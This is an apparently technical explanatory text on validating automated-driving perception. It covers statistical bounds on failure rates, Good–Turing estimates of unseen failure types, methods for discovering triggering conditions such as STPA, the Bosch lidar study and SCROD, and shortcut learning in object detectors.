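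A developer can also begin with an assumption about the failure rate, called a prior, and update it with test results. The formula in Annex C comes from *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) and corresponds to a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible at the start. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on very low rates. It reduces the test distance needed for 95% confidence from 3.0/λ to about 1.9/λ, a cut of more than a third that reflects no additional evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include knowledge from earlier vehicles, because even a small software change can make that knowledge unrepresentative.

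They also rated simulated fleet driving as not yet ready for this purpose. They call their ratings subjective, but they found nothing that could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Estimating the types nobody has seen

The zero-event bound is of little use to a developer whose test cars have failed. But failures provide information that a clean record doesn't, because engineers can sort them into types and count the types that have appeared only once.

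In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method for using this information, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared in a sample, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the missing mass. If f₁ types appear exactly once in a sample of r observations, the probability that the next observation will be of a new type is about f₁/r.

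Recorded failures can provide information about types not yet seen. To see how, we can remove each failure from the record in turn and check whether any of the others are of the same type. If a type was seen only once, none are, so that failure would have been a surprise. The share of such failures is f₁/r.

The mathematics is short if failures follow the Poisson distribution. Let type i occur at a rate of λᵢ per kilometre. After T kilometres, the probability that it has not yet occurred is e^(−λᵢT), and the probability that it has occurred exactly once is λᵢT e^(−λᵢT). Adding over all types gives

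expected failure rate from unseen types = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢT)

expected number of types seen once = Σ λᵢT e^(−λᵢT)

The number of types seen once, f₁, is therefore on average T times the failure rate from unseen types. So we can estimate that rate as f₁/T without knowing how many types there are or how common each is.

Suppose a test fleet records 200 failures in a million kilometres, and 40 of them are of types seen only once. Unseen types are then estimated to cause about 40 failures per million kilometres, and one in five of the next failures is expected to be of a new type. If engineers removed every type they had seen and introduced no new ones, the failure rate would fall from 200 to about 40 per million kilometres. If these failures were false alarms in the AEB system above, which has a limit of one per million kilometres, the rate would still be about 40 times the limit.

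The estimate is uncertain, especially in small samples. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) uses the method to decide when to stop repeating a clustering algorithm, and notes that a rule based on the estimate alone can stop too early. Safety engineers have the same problem, with worse consequences. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ after t observations:

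f₁/t + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/t)

For 200 failures with 40 singletons (types seen once), the estimate is 20% but the 95% limit is 56%. At that limit, unseen types could account for as many as 111 failures per million kilometres. The limit also holds only if the team chose t in advance. A team that checks after every batch and stops when the number looks good needs a wider margin. The formula is too loose for very rare failures. If each kilometre counts as an observation, the margin alone is about 5,000 failures per million kilometres.

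The estimate depends on how people define a type. Suppose 15 of the 40 singletons involve reflective surfaces, such as a tanker, a shop window or a wet road. An engineer who groups them as "reflections" reduces f₁ to 25, and the estimated risk from unseen types falls by more than a third, although the car is the same. The grouping is justified if one fix removes all fifteen. Otherwise it hides the problem, so it is sensible to settle the categories before the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* used fixed categories when it compared its method with Good–Turing. It also treated 4,961 recorded sessions from the SWE-Chat dataset as the entire population, so the estimates could be checked against the true unseen failure probability, which is not known in a road test.

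A record with no failures has no singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is not credible after 100 km. The zero-event bound is appropriate in this case, and after 100 km it gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 100 km.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations with no data to situations with too little. It estimates how much of a system's use will fall in states with less data than a chosen minimum. This suits learned perception, since one picture of an overturned lorry in the training set is hardly better than none. But it measures where data is scarce, and a detector may work well in states with little data or fail on something that appeared thousands of times.

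### Where the assumptions break down

All these calculations require test driving that resembles real use. The example plan in Annex B devotes 5% of data collection to snow, so a million kilometres of testing includes 50,000 km in snow. If the car completes that million without a failure, the bound is 3 failures per million km for all driving but 60 per million km for snow alone. The test cannot rule out a failure rate in snow twenty times the overall bound. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that none of the earlier SOTIF work it reviews examined whether a system that meets a target under one condition also meets it under another.

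Developers can seek out snow, tunnels and dusk, as ISO advises. This finds triggers faster but distorts the measured failure rates. Developers usually correct for this by weighting the results: if snow makes up half the test and 5% of real use, each failure in snow counts as a tenth of a failure. Weighting works for conditions the developer has thought to record, but it cannot correct for an unknown trigger that is common in customers' driving and absent from the test routes. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had used especially challenging routes to justify a specific reduction in road testing.

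Both methods also assume that failures are independent, and on real roads they often are not. A car that drives the same 10 km route 100,000 times covers a million kilometres but passes only the signs and bridges on that route, so the effective sample for the zero-event bound is much smaller than a million kilometres. Repeating a route can also make the Good–Turing estimate too low. A bridge that triggers failures soon produces dozens of them, so its failure type is no longer a singleton and f₁ falls, even though nobody has tested the car anywhere new.

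The software must also stay the same during the test. In safety-critical work it usually doesn't, because developers must find and remove the fault behind any failure. According to ISO, Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the distance count at zero after each fix, as if the car were a new product, may not be enough, and that a failure early in the test can require more additional driving than the original test did.

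An early failure is a sign that the car was worse than hoped, and resetting the distance counter after a fix discards this evidence. With the same limit of one failure per million kilometres, a flat prior, and the pessimistic assumption that the fix changed nothing, one failure raises the total distance needed for 95% confidence from 3.0 to 4.7 million km. If the failure came after 0.1 million km, the car still has 4.6 million km to drive, but a fresh start would require only 3.0 million. If it came after 2.9 million km, 1.8 million km remain, and a fresh start is more than cautious enough.

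Restarting the test for each new version also gives a developer more chances to pass by luck. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if a developer tests ten successive versions that are all at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Betschinske and colleagues describe the related mistake of extending a failed test until the results look right. Sequential tests account for repeated checks. At 99% confidence, however, the standard sequential test can require less distance than the zero-failure test's minimum only if the developer accepts a chance of about 92% or more of rejecting a system that is good enough.

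### Heavy tails

The safety engineer Philip Koopman has raised a more basic objection to finding unknown triggers by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that this approach may never reach acceptable safety if surprises are heavy-tailed, meaning that a large share of them come from a very large number of very rare types.

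Two hypothetical cars each fail 100 times per million kilometres. The first has ten types of failure, each occurring ten times per million kilometres. After a million kilometres, its engineers have almost certainly seen all ten, and fixing them leaves the car nearly free of failures. The second has 100,000 types of failure, each occurring once per billion kilometres. It also fails about 100 times in a million kilometres, but nearly always in a new way, so fixing all the failures seen removes only about 0.1 per cent of the risk.

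Good–Turing estimation can still work when the tail is heavy. In the car with 100,000 types, nearly every observed failure is the only one of its type, so the method correctly estimates that almost all the risk comes from unseen types. But with a heavy tail, fixing one type at a time won't remove the risk, and a quick early drop in the rate of new types doesn't show that they will soon stop appearing.

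The speed of progress depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the number of types with a rate above λ is proportional to λ^(−a), where a is between 0 and 1. The failure rate from unseen types then falls with distance T as T^(a−1). If a = 0.5, halving the rate takes four times the distance, so a fleet with 40 such failures per million kilometres after its first million would need 1.6 billion kilometres to reach one per million. If a = 0.9, halving the rate takes about a thousand times the distance. The value of a has to be measured, and it could easily differ between a motorway function and a city taxi.

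Severity can also be heavy-tailed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a severe crash to winning a lottery in reverse, because it is too rare to appear in most data yet matters more than all the smaller losses. A Good–Turing estimate gives a moment of harmless braking the same weight as a missed pedestrian. A developer can apply the method to severe failures alone, but there will be few of them, so the margin of error will be larger.

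Koopman argues that, because of the heavy tail, the car must behave robustly in situations its developers did not foresee and must detect when it is in one. Developers would then rely less on finding every trigger in advance and more on the car recognising unexpected situations on the road. This would not help when a detector is confidently wrong about an ordinary scene, because the scene may not look unusual.

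## Finding triggers by analysis, road data and simulation

Driving until something goes wrong is a slow way to find triggers, especially if most of them are rare. Developers can also reason about what might confuse a detector, search recordings for unexplained failures, or generate scenes that the test cars never encountered. In each case, they give the detector a scene and look at its output, without examining how the network produced it.

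No method for finding triggers has become standard. Wan (2025) wrote in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method yet existed for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

### Expert analysis

Some classic safety analysis tools are of little use for finding unknown triggers. A cause tree starts from a hazard, such as sudden braking, and works back to the wrong detection that caused it and then to the condition that caused the detection, such as a large branch hanging low over the road. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from a weak component to the consequences for the car. ISO 21448 includes versions of both. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, objects that these methods record how a trigger leads to a hazard but don't help anyone think of the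 trigger.

Guide words are short phrases, such as "not provided", "too late", "too much" and "too short", that analysts combine with each intended action of the car. For example, "brake" becomes "brakes too late" or "brakes too hard". This is a good way to avoid missing a type of hazardous behaviour, but it does not identify the cause. Analysts would write "brakes too late" whether fog or a dark coat confused the detector.

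System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, makes guide words part of a longer procedure. Analysts first draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. The diagram also includes sensors, actuators, human operators and the surroundings (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). The analysts then use the guide words to find unsafe commands. For example, the planning software may not command braking when a pedestrian is ahead. Finally, they record how this could happen. The planner may treat the lane as free because the detector reported nothing, or because the report arrived late.

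STPA can reveal problems that no single component causes, such as a driver and a system that each expect the other to brake. It is weaker at identifying the road conditions that could cause a detector to report nothing, which is the most important step for learned perception. Zhu points out that a necessary deceleration might fail to happen in countless situations. STPA provides no structure for working through them, so experts brainstorm a few, which may be similar to each other. The German STPA study mentioned earlier produced a useful list of scenarios, but the procedure provides no way to tell how many are missing.

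Zhu's own method is meant to supply the missing structure. Experts watch a recorded drive, divide it into phases by the car's intended behaviour, and use guide words to derive hazardous alternatives to that behaviour. For each alternative, they fill in a grid whose rows list elements of the scene, such as the kerb and the cyclist, and whose columns list the stages of sensing, planning and acting. In each cell, they ask whether that element could disturb that stage and so cause the hazardous behaviour.

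In one of Zhu's examples, a car passes a cyclist who has paused at the edge of the lane, and the hazardous alternative is to stop unnecessarily. The grid points to several possible causes of such a stop. The cyclist's clothes may have too little contrast with the ground. The cyclist may be touching a bike rack, which makes the two hard to separate. The planner may take a hand gesture to mean that the cyclist is about to move back into the lane. The slope of the road may also send radar echoes along several paths and create phantom objects.

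Zhu tried the method with 16 developers and test engineers in four workshops of two and a half hours, using ten scenarios from 192 minutes of driving in Hamburg. The participants identified 122 conditions, including remnants of yellow lane markings and a truck that lowers its loading dock onto the road. Only 15 appeared in more than one scenario, so more scenarios would probably have produced more conditions. One participant found it hard to decide when a scenario was "done", and Zhu accepts that nobody can prove such a list complete. The conditions are only potential triggers, because the participants judged them plausible without testing them on a car.

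The results of the last workshop leave open how much the method's elaborate preparation contributes. The experts found 20 conditions by analysing a scenario in the prescribed way. They found another 43 in a session, planned for only 20 minutes, in which they had the grid but no scenario. The comparison is imperfect because the same people had just practised the method, and the counts don't measure the quality of the conditions.

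A trigger catalogue gives experts a list of conditions to start from. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023) built one in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, using the lists in ISO 21448 and a British standard. It divides broad categories such as "environmental conditions" into specific entries such as heavy snow. They applied it to a robot vehicle that uses four lidars to brake for obstacles. The analysis starts with a dry road, clear weather and a stationary object, then adds one condition at a time. In heavy fog, with visibility below 200 metres, the lidar might detect the fog as an object and the robot would brake unnecessarily. Heavy snow might shorten the lidar's range so much that the robot brakes too late. Rain of more than 7.6 mm an hour could make the road so slippery that the calculated safe distance is too short.

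With a catalogue, engineers don't have to remember conditions such as fog, and they can use its numerical thresholds to reproduce those conditions in tests. But the catalogue contains only what its compilers thought of. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues added one condition at a time for simplicity in a first iteration, and this approach also misses combinations, such as a slower vehicle on a curve that a narrow radar beam detects too late.

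Wan stores scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres in an ontology, a structured map of concepts and their relations. Software then generates candidate triggers from the map. The software could produce combinations that nobody had written down, but only of concepts already in the map.

### Failures in recorded driving

Recordings can contain things that no expert would have listed. Disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over from the automated system, are an obvious place to look. Zhu describes software that turns disengagements from Volkswagen's test drives in Hamburg into simulated scenarios. In one, the car correctly detected a cyclist on a crosswalk but failed to give way while turning left. Only three of the 163 objects in that recording mattered.

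Zhu prefers disengagements to accident reports for this purpose. Most accident reports involve human drivers, who have no trouble with many of the scenes that confuse an automated system. But a disengagement happens only if the safety driver notices a problem in time. The reconstruction also starts from the car's own list of objects, so the scenario omits anything the detector missed until someone adds it back. Zhu's software includes steps to correct such errors.

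### The Bosch lidar study

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, looked for failures that existing knowledge does not explain. The researchers, from Bosch and the University of Kaiserslautern, used a neural network trained to detect vehicles and a car with four lidars on its roof. Their recordings, mostly from European highways, included labels for the vehicles actually present. They counted a labelled vehicle as missed if it had no matching detection.

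Two experts first set out what they believed caused misses as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. In their network of seven variables, misses depended directly on occlusion (something hides part of the vehicle), truncation (part of the vehicle lies outside the sensor's field of view) and reflection. Weather affected the road surface and the illumination, which both affected reflection.

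The experts drew the arrows, but the probabilities came from counting cases in a randomly chosen 80% of the data:

P(miss | conditions) = number of misses under these conditions / number of vehicles under these conditions

The other 20% served as a test. For each test vehicle, the researchers looked up the probability of what actually happened to it. Suppose the detector misses only 1% of fully visible vehicles without truncation or reflection. If it misses such a vehicle in the test data, that outcome has a probability of 0.01. The p-value is the share of outcomes in the training data that were at least as improbable. If it is below 5%, the outcome counts as surprising. (Many outcomes have equal probabilities, so the p-value is really a range, and an outcome whose range straddles 5% counts as a fraction of a surprise.)

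The test flags a scene when

number of surprising outcomes > 0.05 × number of outcomes in the scene

One clear surprise is therefore enough to flag a scene with fewer than 20 vehicles. Adee and colleagues took the 5% level from earlier work on anomaly detection rather than basing it on safety. Detecting a vehicle that the network expected the lidar to miss also counts as a surprise, so a flagged scene does not necessarily contain a failure.

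On average, the test flagged 3.68% of the test scenes, few enough for people to examine. The experts reviewed 62 scenes flagged for misses and could name a possible new condition in 33 of them. Adee and colleagues call the other 29 acceptable random occurrences, but add that these scenes may contain a trigger the experts failed to recognise. This reservation is important because a trigger the experts had not imagined would end up in this group.

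One scene could have several suspected conditions. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up 20 times each, vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) 11 times, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. In eight cases the experts suspected a labelling error, so the fault may have been in the ground truth rather than the detector.

The researchers then added some of the suggested conditions to the network and repeated the test. If a condition helps to explain the misses, fewer scenes should be surprising once the network includes it. They also removed truncation, one of the original causes.

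| Change to the network | Variable tested | Change in number of flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Misses | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Add driving context (highway or urban) | Misses | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity | Misses | +29.02% | Rejected |
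| Remove truncation | Misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The rejection of vehicle activity is probably the best argument for the method. The experts had found vehicle activity a plausible trigger in 11 scenes, and without the second test it might have gone into the safety analysis. However, vehicle dimensions were not tested, even though they had come up as often as traffic density, and the choice of conditions depended partly on which labels were available.

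Traffic density is a modest discovery, and too broad to be very useful as it stands. In a doctoral thesis on the same data, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) examined where around the car the misses occurred. Misses far from the car were more common in dense traffic, while misses close to it were more likely in light and medium traffic. Switching the function off in dense traffic would therefore remove some of the risk but leave the misses nearest to the car.

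Correcting for the new variable, traffic density, raised the estimated probability of missing a largely hidden vehicle in one zone around the car from 0.79 to 0.95. A developer who tolerated anything below 0.8 would have accepted the first figure and rejected the second. The accuracy of the correction depends on whether the experts drew the arrows correctly.

Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the network might still be incomplete after many rounds of revision, and that a missing third variable could explain the apparent effect of traffic density. They also assume that scenes of the rare kind appear in the test data but not in the training data. A random split does not ensure this, and if a rare kind of failure is in both sets, the network may learn to treat it as expected.

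The paper first puts the amount of data at "around twenty thousand instances", but later gives 199,645 data points for highways and 863 for urban roads, about ten times as many. Adee's thesis repeats both figures without reconciling them, and its text gives 35 scenes where its table lists 33. By the later figures, only 0.4% of the data came from urban roads, so the results provide little evidence about cities, and it is unsurprising that the test of driving context was inconclusive.

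### Grouping the errors

The Bosch experts had to look through the flagged scenes and work out what they had in common. Slice discovery automates part of this work by looking for error slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable feature and on which a model fails unusually often. Domino (Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2022) is an early method, now mainly of historical interest.

Domino starts with a set of labelled images and the model's output for each. A second network, trained on images paired with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and images with similar content get similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm then groups images that have similar embeddings, correct labels and model predictions. If it used the embeddings alone, it might return "night scenes" as a group even if the model had no trouble at night. The second network can also turn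 text into embeddings, so Domino compares each group with a set of phrases and picks the phrase that best distinguishes the group from the rest of its class.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 known slices. It identified 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but a safety engineer would still have to assume that most slices of this kind remained undiscovered.

Somebody also has to work out what a group of images has in common before it can reveal a trigger. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed 15 people slices from two discovery algorithms and asked where an object detector was likely to fail. The slices helped somewhat compared with a naive baseline, but the participants had difficulty forming hypotheses from them. For example, if ten images show missed pedestrians with umbrellas at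 a crossing on a rainy evening, the cause could be the umbrellas, the rain, the dusk or the crossing.

People seem to do better when they can ask for more images. With AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, a user describes a group in words, receives matching pictures from a very large web collection, marks the model's errors and refines the description. Users found groups with failure rates two to three times as high as those of groups found by automatic clustering. But AdaVision can retrieve only pictures that are already online.

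### Generating the missing images

A developer who has no photograph of a certain car at a certain angle in fog can try to generate one. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, found that an ordinary text-to-image model is too imprecise for this. When they asked one for a blue sports car rotated by 50 degrees on a grey background, the orientation was unreliable and the model mixed up the colours of the car and the background.

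Their pipeline, SCROD (Segment, Control, Rotate, Outpaint, Detect), builds each test image with four models. The first cuts a car out of a photograph. The second paints a new car in the chosen colour, following the outlines of the original. The third turns it to the chosen angle. Software then sets the car's size and position, and the fourth model paints a street or landscape around it from a written prompt. These steps take about 50 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor. The detector under test then receives the image, and the correct answer is already known because the pipeline placed the car.

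In one test, the researchers generated 16 images of a purple SUV on a foggy beach, and a detector called FCOS mistook it for a bus in all 16. When they made the car larger, FCOS was right in 13. FCOS also mistook a purple coupe for a suitcase in all 16 images, but was right every time after they turned the car by ten degrees. Changing one property while keeping the others fixed gives much better evidence of a cause than a collection of photographs that differ in many ways.

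Flaws in the generated images may cause some of the errors. Boreiko and colleagues reply that most of the errors they found are specific to one detector, whereas a badly drawn car should confuse them all. Some of their examples support this. One small detector mistook a sedan on a blue background for an airplane in every image, while three of the other four were never wrong. But when they turned a black sports car by 90 degrees on a blue background, all five detectors failed at least 83% of the time, with guesses that included a mouse, a kite and a giraffe, so the images seem a likely cause. Even an error specific to one detector could come from the generated images, because traces of the image generator may affect one detector and not another. A later section discusses whether a model relies on the same evidence in generated images as in real ones.

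Some of these errors also matter more than others on the road. A car that mistakes an SUV for a bus will probably still brake for it, but a car that mistakes a coupe for a suitcase might not. An error that disappears after a ten-degree turn may last only a moment when both vehicles are moving. SCROD tests the detector alone, so its findings are still only potential triggers.

SCROD can place only one car in an image. Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, removed this restriction with a successor, BEV2EGO. The user places cars on a map seen from above, and the software calculates where each would appear in the camera image and from what angle. A generative model then fills in the surroundings. The researchers generated 1,200 scenes with two cars each and made nine images of every scene. They scored each scene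 by the median of its nine images, so that one odd image could not decide the scene's score.

Small changes in occlusion had large effects. In one scene, a small detector gave a partly hidden blue car a probability of 32%. When the car in front covered slightly more of it, the probability fell to zero. Another detector classified a black sports car behind a green SUV as a boat, and a change of colour corrected the error.

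The ranking of the detectors also changed. Of the five in the main comparison, YOLOv5x6 did best on the standard benchmark, but its failure score on the generated scenes was 31.5, against 17.6 for RT-DETR-l and 11.2 for a version of Faster R-CNN (lower is better). A developer who chose a detector by average accuracy would have picked one that handled these scenes worse than two of the others.

To check whether such findings carry over to real images, Boreiko and colleagues cut cars out of photographs and moved one behind the other in 600 images. The effect of occlusion on the detectors closely matched its effect in the generated scenes, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that the occlusion findings carry over, at least for cars seen from the side, but the check did not cover colour, angle or background. The researchers say that no existing dataset of real scenes allows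 a full comparison.

### Search-based simulation

SCROD tests combinations by brute force, and BEV2EGO draws its scenes at random. Both are slow ways to find a rare failure. Search-based simulation uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.

An engineer begins with a scenario that has adjustable parameters, such as a pedestrian's walking speed, the distance at which she steps out and the height of the sun. The engineer also needs a score for how close the car came to failing, such as the shortest time to collision during the run. The computer simulates a batch of random variants, keeps those that came closest to a collision, changes and recombines their parameters, and simulates the results. After many rounds, the variants tend to cluster around the conditions the system handles worst.

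AVUnit, a test framework that Zhu reviews, uses formal descriptions of the scenario and of the rules the car must obey. Two algorithms then search for variants of the scenario in which the car breaks a rule. The failures they found pointed to 19 insufficiencies in Apollo, an open-source driving system.

This kind of search needs a score that gets worse gradually. If the pedestrian steps out a little later in each run, the time to collision shrinks and the algorithm can follow it. But if a detector fails only when a particular advertisement is on the back of a van, the score may stay the same until the advertisement appears, in which case the search is no better than guessing. The search also can't find this trigger unless the engineer has made the advertisement one of the parameters.

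The simulator also limits the search. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues note that realistic sensor models are very complex to develop and need a great deal of computing power. Some simulations avoid this problem by giving the planning software a perfect list of objects. They can expose bad planning, but they can't reveal triggers for the detector because it never runs. A failed run is also only a single case. To describe the failure in a way others can use, engineers have to vary the parameters around that case and find where the failure stops.

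### Letting language models suggest the cause

Some recent work uses language models, or vision-language models, which process images and text together, to form hypotheses. LADDER, which Ghosh and colleagues published in 2025, retrieves sentences that fit the images a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. A language model takes the difference and proposes attributes that might explain the errors, and the software checks each proposal against the data, so the developer doesn't need a fixed list of attributes. LADDER uses the classifier's internal activations to retrieve the sentences, so it is not strictly a black-box method.

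In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei and colleagues (2025) kept the car in a picture and used a generative model to alter everything around it until an object detector failed. They then produced plain-language descriptions of the resulting scenes so that developers could see what kind of surroundings had caused the failure.

Such models can draw on far more examples than a workshop of 16 people, and their descriptions can include things that no catalogue lists. But a fluent description is easy to believe even when it is wrong. If the model attributes a group of misses to umbrellas when the real cause is dusk, a developer may collect thousands of pictures of umbrellas without fixing the fault. It is safer to treat each description as a hypothesis to be tested, as the Bosch team did with vehicle activity. A vision-language model may also miss the same things as the detector, such as a grey trailer against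 a grey sky, and its description will then leave them out.

### What the input has to contain

These methods can find a trigger only if some input contains it, whether an expert imagined the input, a car recorded it or a computer generated it. Statistical methods can estimate how much risk remains outside those inputs, but they can't identify the triggers that cause it.

Even a very large collection may lack the input that would expose a failure. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise pedestrians partly by the white stripes of a crosswalk. As long as every pedestrian in the recordings, the catalogue and the simulator is on a crosswalk, the detector's outputs are correct, so there is no error to flag, group or search for, even though the detector has depended on the stripes since training.

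## Shortcuts in learned perception and when they are hazardous

A detector that relies partly on crosswalk stripes to find pedestrians has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Whether a shortcut is hazardous depends on where the car drives and how the rest of the car uses the detector's output.

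### What makes a rule a shortcut

In a standard test, developers split a collection of images at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Both parts come from the same streets and cameras, so they contain the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues showed the effect by training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, its accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned location rather than shape.

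| Rule for stars and moons | Training images | New images, same arrangement | New images, other locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorise the training images | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Go by location (shortcut) | Works | Works | Fails |
| Go by shape (intended) | Works | Works | Works |

The researchers wanted the network to use shape, but nothing in the training images favoured shape over location.

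Training tends to settle on whichever rule is easiest to learn. The usual measure of error for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigns to the right answer. If the stripes help a detector assign a pedestrian a probability of 0.99, the error is already about 0.01, and learning what a person looks like can reduce it only slightly. The usual optimisation methods also favour simple functions. Architecture also affects which shortcuts a network can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the type common in image recognition, could not have learned the location shortcut in the stars and moons example.

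More data rarely helps by itself, since another million images from the same streets will mostly show pedestrians on the same crosswalks.

### Overfitting, missing data and useful context

An overfitted model has learned details of its training images that don't recur, so an ordinary test exposes it. A shortcut passes that test.

Missing data is harder to tell apart from a shortcut. A detector that has never seen an overturned lorry may miss one because it had no examples to learn from, and any pictures of overturned lorries would probably help. A detector that relies on a shortcut has seen plenty of pedestrians but misses an ordinary one because the usual cue is absent. The developer then needs pictures of pedestrians without the cue, and more pictures with it could make matters worse. The two problems often occur together, since a cue becomes a shortcut partly because the training set has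 few exceptions to it.

A good detector can use context, since a crosswalk does make a pedestrian more likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an object is a pedestrian are the odds given the surroundings, multiplied by the strength of the evidence from the object itself. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the odds given the surroundings are 1 to 10 on a crosswalk and 1 to 1,000 elsewhere. If a blurred upright shape is 50 times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is there as when one is not, the probability of a pedestrian is 83% on the crosswalk and 5% elsewhere. If the view is clear and the evidence is 100,000 to 1, the probability is at least 99% in both places. Context should therefore matter most when the evidence from the object is weak. A detector that misses a clearly visible person because there are no crosswalk stripes relies too heavily on context.

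People use context in roughly the legitimate way. According to Geirhos and colleagues, people react faster to objects in expected surroundings, but their judgements suffer much less than a network's when the context is missing. Networks can also use context without depending on it completely. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) compared 32 image classifiers in *Time for a Background Check!* and found that the more powerful ones could extract more information from the background alone, but were also better at recognising the object when the background was removed or replaced.

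Even correct use of context is a problem for safety. The blurred pedestrian away from the crosswalk gets a probability of only 5%, but a collision with her would be just as severe. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes the same trade-off in another field, where context "helps on average and hurts on the exceptions".

### How an average score hides a shortcut

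Take an invented detector that finds 99% of pedestrians on crosswalks and 60% of those elsewhere. In the test set, 95% of the pedestrians are on crosswalks. The share it finds overall, its recall, is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 97%

In a city centre where 40% of pedestrians cross elsewhere, the same detector has a recall of

0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 60% ≈ 83%

The detector misses 295 of 10,000 pedestrians in the test set and 1,660 of 10,000 in the city centre. The increase comes entirely from the different mix of pedestrians, since the detector and its recall for each of the two groups are the same in both settings.

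The average also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Raising recall from 60% to 99% for pedestrians away from crosswalks would add only two percentage points to the test score. A detector that finds 96.5% of pedestrians everywhere would score half a point lower than this one on the test set, but 13 points higher in the city centre.

Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the gap, but someone first has to think to label crosswalks. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) makes the same point about detectors in general, that a model may learn to link a class with other objects in the scene and standard metrics would not show it. The smaller group may also be too small to measure well. Of 1,000 test pedestrians, only 50 are away from a crosswalk, so a measured recall of 60% could easily reflect a true recall anywhere from 46% to 74%.

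The gap alone doesn't prove that the stripes are responsible. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may also be farther from the car or partly hidden by parked vehicles. A better test is to take images in which the detector finds a pedestrian, remove only the stripes, and see whether it still finds the pedestrian.

### Shortcuts measured in driving models

Published evidence on driving is limited. The studies below used research models, public datasets and simulators, and none traced a shortcut through to a hazardous manoeuvre by a real car.

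Detectors' use of road context to find vehicles is the closest real counterpart to the crosswalk example. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) trained a detector on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, and set its internal signals to zero wherever the image showed road. This reduced its performance on vehicles much more than doing the same for sky, especially for small vehicles. In a simulated scene, another detector found three of four vehicles, but only one after the researchers masked the road. They suggest that networks learn roads early because roads look simple and uniform and fill far more of the image than vehicles do.

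This dependence did not hold on Virtual KITTI, a synthetic driving dataset, where removing any one type of background changed the detection of at most about 3% of cars. Also, no car will encounter a blanked-out road, so part of the damage from that edit may come from its strangeness.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, offer stronger evidence on backgrounds, though it comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They moved objects onto new natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. Misses rose by 90% to 227%, while false alarms fell. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, misses more than tripled, but average precision, the standard benchmark score, kept 89% of its original value.

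To check that poor image editing had not caused their earlier result, Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted objects in unedited photographs by how often they occur in that kind of scene. Compared with the middle fifth, the fifth in the least typical surroundings had 29% to 66% more misses, and the fifth in the most typical surroundings unexpectedly had 8% to 23% more. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that performance declines steadily as the background becomes less related to the object, but it measures relatedness by meaning rather than by how often things occur together. Until someone reconciles these results, developers should test typical scenes as well as unusual ones.

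In *ContextShift*, the detectors proposed no box for most of the objects they missed, so lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of those objects. An emergency braking system with this weakness could not compensate just by braking at lower confidence.

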